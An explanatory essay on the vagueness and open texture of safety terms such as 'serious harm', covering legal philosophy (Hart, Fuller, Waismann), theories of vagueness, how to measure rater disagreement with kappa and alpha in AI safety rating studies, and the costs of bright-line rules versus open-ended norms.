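# Open texture and vagueness of safety terms in standards and regulation

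## What it means for a safety term to be vague

A safety term is a word or phrase in a rule, technical standard or safety claim that determines whether something counts as dangerous. For example, a law might require manufacturers to report every incident in which a product causes "serious harm". Serious harm clearly includes blindness and excludes a scratch, but the term is vague because people who speak the language well and know all the facts still hesitate or disagree about many injuries in between. Philosophers have argued about vagueness since ancient Greece.

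In safety engineering, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as an exposed blade or a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The definitions of hazard and risk both depend on the word "harm", so any unclarity in it affects most of a safety case. An AI model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs, using internal distinctions that need not match human ones. An AI system is the whole product built around the model, including its interface, filters and connected tools.

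### Borderline cases, and three things that resemble them

Most philosophers hold that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. Some cases are borderline only relative to a way of checking. For example, a boy may look neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese, but his mother can compute his body mass index, and he counts as obese if it exceeds 30. A case is an absolute borderline case if no further inquiry could settle it. Before a worker's swollen wrist is X-rayed, nobody knows whether the injury is serious because nobody knows what it is. If the X-ray shows a hairline crack that will heal by itself in five weeks, some people who know this will still not know whether to call the injury serious.

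An investigator facing an unclear incident should therefore first ask whether a missing fact would clear it up. People can give up too early on questions that seem to have no answer. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, but someone who didn't know this might think the tail has no definite starting point.

Borderline status also limits what anyone can honestly claim. In the encyclopedia's example, a ferry owner who concedes that the ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" concedes not knowing that it is seaworthy. The same should hold for a safety case. If its author grants that the remaining risk is a borderline case of "acceptable", they can no longer honestly assert that it is acceptable.

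Ambiguity differs from vagueness and is easier to fix. Suppose the reporting law covers "serious harm to a child". "Child" can mean either a person's offspring of any age or a young person, and a drafter can remove the doubt about a forty-year-old daughter by declaring which meaning applies. But declaring that it means "young person" leaves the word vague, since nobody can point to the day on which childhood ends. A drafter who writes "child means anyone under eighteen" has replaced the ordinary concept with a sharper one. That is often wise, but it is a choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such choices by their simplicity, closeness to existing usage and fruitfulness.

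A general term covers many different things, but that alone does not make it vague. "Serious harm" covers a severed hand, a deep burn and the loss of sight, which have little in common medically, yet each is a clear case. "Prime number" is also general, and it has no borderline cases.

Contested values cause more trouble. Two people who agree on which burns and fractures are serious may still disagree about whether a company seriously harms someone by publishing a true but humiliating fact about them, because they disagree about how much privacy matters. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as justice, democracy and fairness "essentially contested", which Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, summarises as meaning that people permanently and legitimately dispute how to apply them correctly. Definitions of harm compete partly because a numerical threshold can settle doubts about degree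 but not disputes over what counts as harm.

### The sorites argument

Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In its traditional form, set out briefly in *Vagueness* (Mahtani 2018), one starts with a heap of a million grains, adds the premise that "heap" has no sharp boundary, and must conclude that a single grain is a heap. The argument works just as well on a series of injuries that differ only in how long they take to heal, each taking one hour less than the one before.

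1. An injury that takes 8,760 hours (a year) to heal is serious.
2. If an injury that takes *n* hours to heal is serious, then so is an injury that takes *n* − 1 hours.
3. So an injury that takes 8,759 hours is serious, and by the same reasoning one that takes 8,758 hours, and so on down.
4. After 8,759 applications of premise 2, an injury that takes one hour to heal is serious.

The conclusion is absurd. One can also start with a bruise that fades in an hour and add an hour at a time to "prove" that a year-long injury is not serious. Since the reasoning is valid and premise 1 is hard to deny, we have to reject premise 2. But in standard logic, denying premise 2 means accepting that for some *n* an injury of *n* hours is serious while an injury of *n* − 1 hours is not. Hardly anyone believes that a single hour separates serious harm from lesser harm. The paradox has lasted because premise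 2 seems false once one sees where it leads, but so does its denial.

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, applies the argument to a rule against careless driving. Losing one molecule of rubber does not make a tyre bald, so on this reasoning no tyre ever goes bald, and no one can break the rule by driving on bald tyres. A company makes a milder argument that relies on something like premise 2 when it argues that today's incident was barely worse than the last one it left unreported.

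Adding a middle category, so that injuries are serious, borderline or not serious, does not remove the vagueness, because the middle category has vague boundaries too. People are as unsure when twilight begins as they are when night does, and in the same way there is no definite point at which injuries stop being clearly serious and become borderline. "Borderline case" therefore has borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Some of them think it is an illusion and point out that ordinary speakers never talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders reply that ordinary speakers also avoid repeating "know" ("she knows that he knows that she knows"), which is confusing but still means something. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument where rules are concerned, because a rule that sends "unclear cases" to a committee will produce disputes over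 which cases are unclear enough to send.

### Open texture

Suppose the drafters replace "serious injury" with "any injury that keeps a person in hospital for more than 24 hours". This removes most doubts about how severe an injury must be. Some years later, hospitals start treating patients at home, with remote monitoring and a nurse who visits twice a day. It is then unclear whether these patients are "in hospital", although the same wording was clear when the drafters chose it.

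The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture" in "Verifiability" (1945). His original German phrase meant "the porosity of concepts". He was attacking a crude form of verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning lies in how one would verify it. In his example, a creature passes every test for being a cat, then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The way people use "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, because nobody has ever needed it to. Waismann concluded that "this is a cat" can never be completely verified.

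Open texture differs from vagueness, although lawyers often use the words interchangeably. A rule requiring headlights "after dark" is vague in the ordinary sense, and its drafter can plan for arguments about dusk. Open texture means that even the most precise term can become vague when it meets something nobody expected, which a drafter can't plan for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which a bird meets every criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Austin thought that words literally fail us at that point.

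Even a very long definition would not close the gap, because a definition lists features, and drafters pick the features that separate the cases they have thought of. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, gives Waismann's argument that no set of rules can determine how a term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage them all. A new case may have every listed feature, plus another that nobody thought worth mentioning. Drafters can add a clause about treatment at home, and probably should, but unforeseen cases can also make it unclear what counts as "treatment" or "home".

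*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The cat example does mix them, since it is partly about what "cat" means and partly about what anyone could be sure of. The objection changes little for someone who writes rules, because the case of the patient at home needs a new decision whether the problem is one of meaning or of knowledge.

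### Core, penumbra and purpose

Lawyers know these problems chiefly through a rule about a park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Plainly an automobile has to stay out. Bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes are harder. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use it to communicate at all. Around the core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Deduction gives out in the penumbra. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," Hart wrote, and so somebody has to decide, and take responsibility for deciding. Hart was answering the American legal realists, whose attention to difficult appeals had led them, he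 believed, to underrate how often the law is clear. (Researchers have since turned the rule into experiments.)

"Serious harm" has both a core, which includes blindness, and a penumbra, which includes a cracked wrist. Other safety terms may have very little core. Schauer thinks that some legal phrases, such as "the best interests of the child", are all penumbra if one looks only at the words. Hart was more hopeful. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he held that even a demand for a "safe system" of work has extreme cases that anyone can recognise from the start, though he added that these are not likely to come up in practice. If he is right, the existence of clear cases is little help to a person who must apply a phrase like "acceptable risk", because the cases they have to decide will usually be unclear.

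The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller challenged Hart's idea that a rule's words have a core of settled meaning. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in everyday speech, but someone who knows the purpose of the rule against vehicles in the park would hesitate to apply it. Fuller argued that easy cases are easy because they clearly fall within the rule's purpose. A noisy car defeats the rule whether it exists to keep the park quiet or to protect people out for a stroll, and we see this so quickly that we don't notice we have thought about purpose.

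Fuller gives a clearer example, a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning sits upright, snoring gently. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger is asleep, although the statute was meant to stop what the other man is doing. The term "serious harm" can raise the same problem, as when a surgeon uses a robot to remove a gangrenous leg exactly as planned. Losing a leg is a central example of grave bodily injury, but no sensible regulator wants an incident report about this operation.

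In the preface to a 1983 collection of essays, as Schauer reports, Hart eventually accepted that a rule's wording need not fix its core. A legal system can fix the core by the rule's purpose or the lawmakers' intent instead, and the truck might well then be allowed to stay. As Schauer reads him, Hart still denied that every legal system has to work this way, whereas Fuller thought that reading for purpose was part of the nature of law. Schauer also argues, against Fuller, that words carry meaning before anyone asks what the rule is for. The truck is a striking counterexample only because a truck *is* a vehicle, and nobody would worry about the rule if the patriots proposed a bed of poppies.

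Hart's 1961 chapter seems to contain a stronger reply, though he did not present it as one. He wrote that lawmakers' ignorance of fact leads to an "indeterminacy of aim". The people who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but they had not thought about a child's electric toy car, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for the pleasure of children. The purpose of the rule cannot settle that case because it is not yet defined on that point. Someone must choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite. An appeal to purpose resolves the case of the amputated leg, but it helps the regulator much less with a kind of injury that the lawmakers never imagined.

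Courts consider both a word's meaning and the statute's purpose. In *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case that Endicott discusses, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor, at a time when the law required pneumatic tyres on any "vehicle". The magistrates acquitted him. The appeal court reversed their decision, reasoning that Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels damage them. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means in English, but they disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word in that statute. Endicott adds that the answer might be different under a statute that taxed vehicles. Similarly, a definition of "serious harm" copied from a compensation law into a reporting law may cover different cases there.

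### What theories of vagueness tell a drafter

Philosophers disagree about what is going on in a borderline case, and the main theories point drafters in somewhat different directions.

Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can find. On this view, an injury becomes serious at an exact number of hours. Williamson explains our ignorance of that number by a margin for error. A person knows that a 600-hour injury is serious only if they are not right merely by luck, which requires that a 599-hour injury be serious too. That condition fails at the boundary, so nobody can know that they have reached it. If Williamson is right, a vague rule has one correct answer in every case, including cases where no company or court could discover it. Anyone who wants to be certain of complying has to stay some distance from the boundary.

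Supervaluationists think instead that usage leaves many boundaries admissible. Suppose, with invented figures, that any boundary between 300 and 1,000 hours fits the way people use "serious". An injury of 2,000 hours is then serious, because it counts as serious on every admissible boundary. For an injury of 600 hours, "this is serious" is neither true nor false, but "either this is serious or it is not" is still true, because it holds on every admissible boundary. Drafters may find this the most natural of the theories, because it treats a numerical definition as a choice of one admissible boundary. A boundary of 5,000 hours would not be admissible, because it would reclassify injuries that everybody already calls serious. Oddly, supervaluationists must also accept the sentence "some hour marks the boundary", since it is true on every admissible boundary, even though they do not mean that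 there is such an hour.

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). On this view, premise 2 of the sorites argument is very slightly less than fully true in the middle of the series, and thousands of these slight errors add up to an absurd conclusion. The usual rule gives "A and B" the lower of the values of A and B, so for an injury exactly halfway along the series, "it is serious and it is not serious" has the value 0.5, whereas in classical logic it is false. Critics object that the theory replaces one implausibly sharp line with infinitely many, one for each degree.

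The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* shows one way to obtain graded values for a term such as "tall". It treats the threshold for tallness as variable, with a normal distribution around 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and computes the probability that a man's height exceeds it. The probability is 0.5 at 180 cm, about 0.84 at 185 cm and about 0.98 at 190 cm. It rises smoothly with height, whereas a fixed threshold would make it jump from 0 to 1. A rule whose consequences increase gradually with the severity of an injury matches such a curve better than a rule with one cut-off.

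A drafter probably does not have to choose among these theories. Endicott notes that philosophers dispute whether they matter even to legal philosophy, and none of them supplies a boundary for "serious harm" that anyone could look up. Many legal philosophers, including Hart, conclude that judges have discretion in borderline cases. But the manufacturer has to decide whether to report the cracked wrist before any judge has decided whether it counts as serious harm.

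## Measuring how far people disagree about a term

The manufacturer can at least find out how much the people who will apply the term "serious harm" disagree about it. Several of them classify the same cases independently, then do it again a few weeks later. Someone compares their answers and reads the reasons they gave.

### Collecting cases and judgements

The amount of disagreement measured depends largely on the choice of cases. Almost any term will look clear if nearly all the cases are obvious. A test of "serious harm" needs some obvious cases, such as a lost eye or a scratch, because a rater who gets them wrong is probably not paying attention. Most of the cases should be borderline, such as a cracked wrist, a burn that leaves a faint scar, or a night in hospital for observation.

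When there are thousands of candidate cases, a program can pick out the doubtful ones. To find difficult examples of requests that people type into AI models, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained a group of classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on labelled requests. They then kept the new requests to which the classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were adversarial, for example because the writer had hidden the real aim inside a story. This method finds cases that are hard for a classifier, but people may find some of them easy.

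Raters should not see anything that could make their answers more alike. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts judged what AI agents did when operating a phone, without knowing which model they were judging, how an automated system had scored it or what the other expert had said. They could flag a case as ambiguous, and they had a separate label for actions that were incomplete or aimed at the wrong target, so they didn't have to call a failed action "safe". Agreement computed after raters discuss their answers partly measures how persuasive they are. In this study, a third expert settled the uncertain cases, but the researchers computed agreement from the original answers.

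Before the second round, the organiser should shuffle the cases and wait long enough for people to forget their first answers. Offering "unsure" as an answer also helps, as does asking for a sentence of explanation, at least on the doubtful cases.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that two raters judge the same 1,000 outputs of an AI model, with these results:

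| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Rater A: harmless | 30 | 900 | 930 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 outputs, or 94%. But each labels 93% of the outputs harmless, so they would often agree even if they assigned labels at random in those proportions. Both would say "harmless" on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of outputs and "harmful" on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, so they would agree by chance on about 87%.

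Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The modest value here fits the table, which shows that the two raters agreed on only 40 of the 100 outputs that at least one of them called harmful. Adding 900 obviously harmless outputs would raise raw agreement to about 97%, but kappa only to about 0.56.

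However, kappa depends on the mix of cases. If the two raters had again agreed on 940 outputs, but each had called half of all outputs harmful, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. So a kappa from deliberately difficult cases is a poor guide to how often raters will agree on ordinary ones. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. The two experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* agreed on 85% of 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.91.

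Many studies use a scale of harm instead of a yes-or-no question. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, works for any number of raters and can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. This can make people seem to agree about a term more than they do. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters gave the same grade to 79% of GPT-4o's outputs, yet alpha was 0.94, because the raters who disagreed were usually one grade apart. Across the models in the study, people most often disagreed over whether an output was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful". This one-grade difference hardly matters for ranking outputs, but it decides whether a company has broken a rule that forbids any harmful output. It is therefore worth converting the grades into the rule's yes-or-no classification and computing kappa on that as well.

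### Experiments with everyday words

Psychologists have long measured how far people disagree about ordinary nouns. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs such as "apple–fruit" and asked whether the first thing belonged to the category. The students judged the same pairs again in a second session, and 24 other students rated how typical each thing was of its category. In both sessions, the first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about things of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about these between sessions.

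The changes of mind are more informative than the disagreements. If each student had their own sharp boundary for "furniture", they would disagree with one another but each would stay consistent. A company whose staff disagreed in this way could let one person classify every incident. That doesn't work if the same person calls a cracked wrist serious in March and minor in April. The company then needs a sharper term, or at least a record of earlier decisions to follow.

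Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the students' answers. The more typical a thing was, the more likely they were to include it in the category, and most of the data fitted a smooth curve. Some of the exceptions were things that people didn't know well, which is a reason to let raters say that they don't understand a case. Others had an appearance that suggested one category and an underlying nature that suggested another. Hampton describes an earlier experiment about an animal born to two zebras that, after a special diet, looks and behaves like a horse. Only a third of the participants said that it was really a zebra. They probably disagreed because some gave more weight to parentage and others to appearance, and no numerical cut-off would resolve that. Raters could split in the same way over whether it is "serious harm"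 when a chatbot recommends a lethal dose to someone who ignores the advice, depending on whether they consider the danger or the result.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a concept people hold. They recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them one animal or one American politician. Someone assigned the finch, for example, answered 36 questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and saw each question twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time, about what chance would produce. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that allowed for the 12% inconsistency. This produced between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

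These numbers probably overstate the problem for someone who writes rules, because two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about which birds are finches. The repeated questions also came within a single task, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. Marti and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. The guesses stayed near two-thirds across most levels of actual agreement, and most people whose answers almost nobody shared still thought they were in the majority. A drafter's feeling that everyone understands "serious" the same way is therefore poor evidence that they do.

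Legal training doesn't seem to reduce disagreement much. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) turned Hart's rule about vehicles in the park into a set of experiments. In one of them, 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 people recruited online considered 25 things, including a bicycle, a canoe, a pair of crutches and Fuller's memorial truck. Some participants simply said whether each thing was a vehicle, and all three groups split roughly evenly over the canoe. About 5% of each group denied that a car or a bus is a vehicle, probably because a few people answered carelessly, so 5% dissent on a doubtful case may not be real disagreement.

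Tobia gave the other participants evidence that lawyers use, either a dictionary definition or examples of how people use the word, but replaced "vehicle" with an invented word so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Nearly every judge who used the dictionary counted canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as vehicles, while nearly every judge who used the examples did not. Most dictionary users even accepted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder. Definitions tend to be broad, whereas examples of usage mostly concern typical members of a category. An experiment with 2,835 people and ten terms, including "weapon", again found large differences between the methods. People can therefore disagree widely about the "ordinary meaning" of a safety term until someone specifies how to establish it.

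When people split evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle, they may all be unsure, or half may be sure that it is and the other half sure that it isn't. A single round of yes-or-no questions can't distinguish these cases, so the procedure includes a second round and an "unsure" option.

Safety claims also contain words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the authors meant. Readers tended to give figures closer to 50% than the official ones, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their figures closer to the official ones. A number in the sentence itself may therefore bring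 readers much closer to the intended meaning than a definition in an annex.

### People judging AI outputs

Developers use people's judgements of what is harmful to train and test AI models, so disagreement among raters can affect how a model behaves. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the most ratings per conversation. Most rating projects use three to five raters for each conversation, but in this one 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as an overall rating of "unsafe" from that person. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

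In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority view on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd had labelled them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed breaches that the crowd missed. Or they may have a broader notion of "unsafe" than the public does. The percentages fit both explanations, so a developer who wants to know which is right would have to go through the disputed conversations with both groups.

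Raters haven't come to agree noticeably more since then. On the difficult requests that Ferrao and colleagues selected, their raters reached a kappa of 0.55 when choosing between "safe" and "harmful". The raters had first used four grades, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Their labels matched those in the original data set for only 72% of the requests, so a classifier trained on one set of labels would learn the opposite of the other set for more than a quarter of them.

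Agreement also varies with the model whose outputs people judge. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the replies of four models on a five-point scale of harm. Alpha was 0.80 overall, but it ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The most frequent disagreement across the models was over whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, neither of which does harm. If nearly all of a model's replies are harmless, a few such disagreements could lower alpha a lot, so the lower alpha for Claude doesn't necessarily mean that people understand harm less well when they read its replies.

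### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The remedy for a low kappa depends on why people disagree, which kappa doesn't measure. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish operational failure, where raters misunderstand the task or do it badly, from ambiguity in the written policy and from differences in values. Better training and quality control can fix operational failures, ambiguous wording needs rewriting, and differences in values require deliberation about whose view should count. Someone testing a safety term also has to check whether people disagree because they lack facts, or because the case would stay borderline whatever anyone did.

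Careless raters make mistakes on clear cases as well as doubtful ones. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who gave every conversation the same label or often finished in less than half, a third or a quarter of the typical time. Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, since an experienced rater may be both fast and right. Raters who misunderstand the task make more regular mistakes. For example, a rater who should judge only the chatbot's reply may judge the whole exchange, and so mark polite refusals as unsafe whenever the user asked for something terrible. Talking to that rater may help more than rewriting the definition of harm.

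Disagreement caused by missing context can look just like disagreement caused by a vague term. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), raters with a background in AI safety judged the outputs of models that handle both text and images. Average kappa was 0.85 for one group of tasks but only 0.63 for malicious image editing, because raters sometimes couldn't infer the harmful purpose from the edited image alone. A small change to a photograph, for example, might be a harmless repair or a forgery. Researchers can test whether missing context caused the disagreement by showing raters the original picture and the user's instruction and having them judge again. If the raters now agree, the concept of harm was clear enough and they had lacked information.

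If careful raters have all the facts and still disagree because the case is borderline, one would expect them to hesitate, choose "unsure" more often and change their answers in the second round. Their explanations would also mention the same features. Two raters might both write that the wrist will heal by itself in five weeks, but one concludes that the injury is minor and the other that five weeks is a long time. More precise wording can settle such a case because neither rater cares much which answer is chosen.

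People who disagree because their values differ are more likely to be confident and to give the same answer each time, and they tend to cite different considerations. One person may call a joke harmless because nobody could act on it, while another calls it harmful because it demeans a group. *Just a strange pic* (2025), which examines how people rate the safety of AI-generated images, draws on earlier findings that raters bring their own experiences and moral intuitions to the task. If answers differ between, say, older and younger raters, that is evidence that their values differ, but it isn't conclusive, because members of one group may have context that the others lack, such as recognising a slur or a drug name.

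Explanations are useful here, but people can't always say accurately how they reached a decision, and they may invent a reason afterwards. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each rater's working rules from the labels alone. They list 483 safety-related concepts, such as "ammunition", and use a program to mark which occur in each text. They then fit a simple model to each rater's labels. The model assumes that a text is safe unless it contains concepts that the rater treats as evidence of harm. Comparing these models shows, for instance, that one rater reacts to any mention of weapons and another doesn't. The method correctly predicted more than 80% of the labels given by language models acting as raters. In the DICES ratings, the researchers used it to find systematic differences in safety priorities between demographic groups.

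In practice ambiguity and values often overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that bans "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a history teacher may quote a slur. Whoever fills that gap in the wording has to decide how much the offence matters compared with the lesson.

### What a majority vote hides

Most projects take the majority answer as the label and discard the rest. A conversation that 53 of 104 raters call unsafe then gets the same label as one that all 104 call unsafe. Anyone who later uses the labels can't tell the borderline cases from the clear ones or see where the policy needs work.

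With small panels, the majority answer also depends partly on chance. Suppose 40% of all potential raters would call a certain output harmful. A randomly chosen panel of three will label it harmful if at least two members belong to that 40%, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. With five raters, the probability is still about 32%. Two randomly chosen panels of three will therefore give the same output different labels almost half the time, even if every rater is careful and perfectly consistent.

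A majority vote can also overrule the people who know most about a harm. Suppose an output insults a group that makes up a fifth of the raters. If everyone in that group calls the output harmful but only a tenth of the other raters do, 28% of all raters call it harmful and the official label is "harmless". Someone should look at such a case before discarding the minority's view, even though the minority isn't always right.

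Keeping every individual answer, including any "unsure" votes, avoids most of this loss and takes almost no extra effort, but someone still has to choose a threshold. Tobia points out that one could count something as a vehicle in the ordinary sense if at least 50% of people call it one, or require 75%. Something that 60% of people call a vehicle would count under the first rule but not the second. A company that surveys its staff about the cracked wrist has to make the same kind of choice, however many answers it collects.

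## Choosing how precise a rule should be and who settles the rest

The company would not need to survey its staff about the cracked wrist if lawmakers had required a report whenever an injury keeps someone in hospital for more than 24 hours. That would be a bright-line rule, a legal norm whose content the lawmakers fix in advance. "Report every incident that causes serious harm" is an open-ended norm, because companies, regulators and courts work out much of its content when they apply it. (American lawyers call open-ended norms "standards", which invites confusion with technical standards, the documents of requirements and methods that bodies such as ISO publish.)

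### What each kind of law costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of that work before anyone acts if they write a bright-line rule, whereas under an open-ended norm each company has to do it, and a court may have to do it again afterwards. A bright-line rule is therefore more attractive the more often people will apply it.

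Suppose, with invented figures, that the 24-hour rule costs 1,000,000 euros to draft, because lawmakers have to study injury records and argue over the cut-off, and 1,000 euros to apply to each incident. The serious-harm norm costs only 100,000 euros to draft but 10,000 per incident, because a doctor, a lawyer and sometimes a judge have to assess each one. The rule costs 900,000 euros more to draft but saves 9,000 on every incident, so it is cheaper overall if there are more than 100 incidents.

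| Incidents | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 10,100,000 |

This assumes that the norm stays expensive to apply, but court decisions and regulators' published answers can make later incidents easier to classify. If the norm's cost fell to 2,000 euros per incident after the first 50, the rule would need 500 incidents to break even with the norm.

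Mistakes also cost money. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it ought to cover. Under the 24-hour rule, a company must report a healthy person whom a cautious doctor kept in hospital for two nights, but not someone who lost the sight of one eye and went home the same evening. People who apply a vaguer norm also make mistakes, but they can take the lost sight into account.

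Suppose a needless report costs 5,000 euros and a missing one costs 50,000, because the fault goes on to injure other people. If the rule produces a needless report in 10% of incidents and misses a necessary one in 4%, its errors cost an average of 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 euros per incident. If the norm produces a needless report in 5% and misses a necessary one in 1%, its errors cost 250 + 500 = 750 euros. The full cost per incident is then 3,500 euros under the rule and 10,750 under the norm, and the rule becomes cheaper overall at the 125th incident instead of just after the 100th. But if the rule misses a necessary report in 20% of incidents, its full cost per incident rises to 11,500 euros and it never becomes cheaper than the norm.

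The error rates are the hardest of these numbers to find. Drafters can estimate them by applying both wordings to the same past incidents and asking experts which results are wrong. But past incidents won't show how well either wording works in unforeseen cases, such as hospital treatment at home.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when someone gives it content. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule, and officials can apply a norm crudely, for instance by asking only whether a bone broke. Adding "or any permanent loss of sight" to the 24-hour rule would remove its worst error with little extra effort.

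The totals also don't show how the costs are divided. Lawmakers bear the cost of drafting, while companies and courts bear most of the cost of applying the law. A parliament short of time may therefore leave a term open even if a precise rule would be cheaper overall. A small firm that can't afford 10,000 euros of advice may guess what an open-ended norm requires, so such a norm can lead to worse behaviour as well as higher bills.

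### Whether vagueness is useful in itself

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a vague term can make a law better, apart from making it easier to draft. Endicott argues that it can, because precision can be arbitrary too. A sharp line treats cases on either side differently even when they don't differ in any way that matters.

Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argues that open-ended norms do guide people, despite the common complaint that they don't. He uses the example of a "reasonable speed" law that an Ohio court considered in 1917. A driver under that law has to think about what speed suits the circumstances, such as the state of the road and the traffic. Waldron thinks this kind of guidance respects people's ability to reason as much as a speed limit does.

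The philosopher Roy Sorensen denies that vagueness has any function in law. Lanius explains in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* that Sorensen thinks most arguments for its value confuse it with generality. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court ordered schools to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". The phrase was useful because it could cover different timetables in different districts. It is much less clear that anyone benefited when a timetable was a borderline case of "deliberate speed".

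Sorensen also claims that vague laws make judges lie. No inquiry can settle an absolute borderline case, but a judge must still decide it and will usually write as though the law contained the answer. Lanius rejects both of Sorensen's claims. The claim about lying seems too strong, because a judge can say openly that the statute left the case undecided and then give reasons for the choice. Hart thought that judges in the penumbra had to take responsibility in this way.

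Suppose a safety rule requires operators to keep warehouse robots "a safe distance" from people. Replacing this with "two metres" would be too strict for a slow, light robot and too lax for a fast one that carries pallets, as Endicott's argument suggests. But the drafter could also write "at least half a metre more than the distance the robot needs to stop". That wording is just as general, since it covers every robot, load and floor, but it has far fewer borderline cases. Nearly all the benefit of "a safe distance" came from its generality, as Sorensen would predict.

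Now suppose the rule requires operators to "supervise the robot adequately". Nobody has a formula for adequate supervision. If a drafter invented one, such as a glance at the screen every thirty seconds, operators could comply without paying attention. Endicott's argument is stronger here. The borderline cases still do no good in themselves, but the drafter can't remove them without making the rule worse.

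Waldron's position may be closer to Sorensen's than it first appears. Waldron's later *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* discusses value words such as "reasonable" and "excessive", and grants that their indeterminacy is not vagueness in the philosophers' sense. It also raises the practical difficulty that people who apply such a word to their own conduct may judge differently from the officials who later apply it to them. An operator may honestly think the supervision adequate and still be fined. Before adopting the word, a regulator can check for such disagreement by having operators and inspectors classify the same cases and computing kappa between the two groups.

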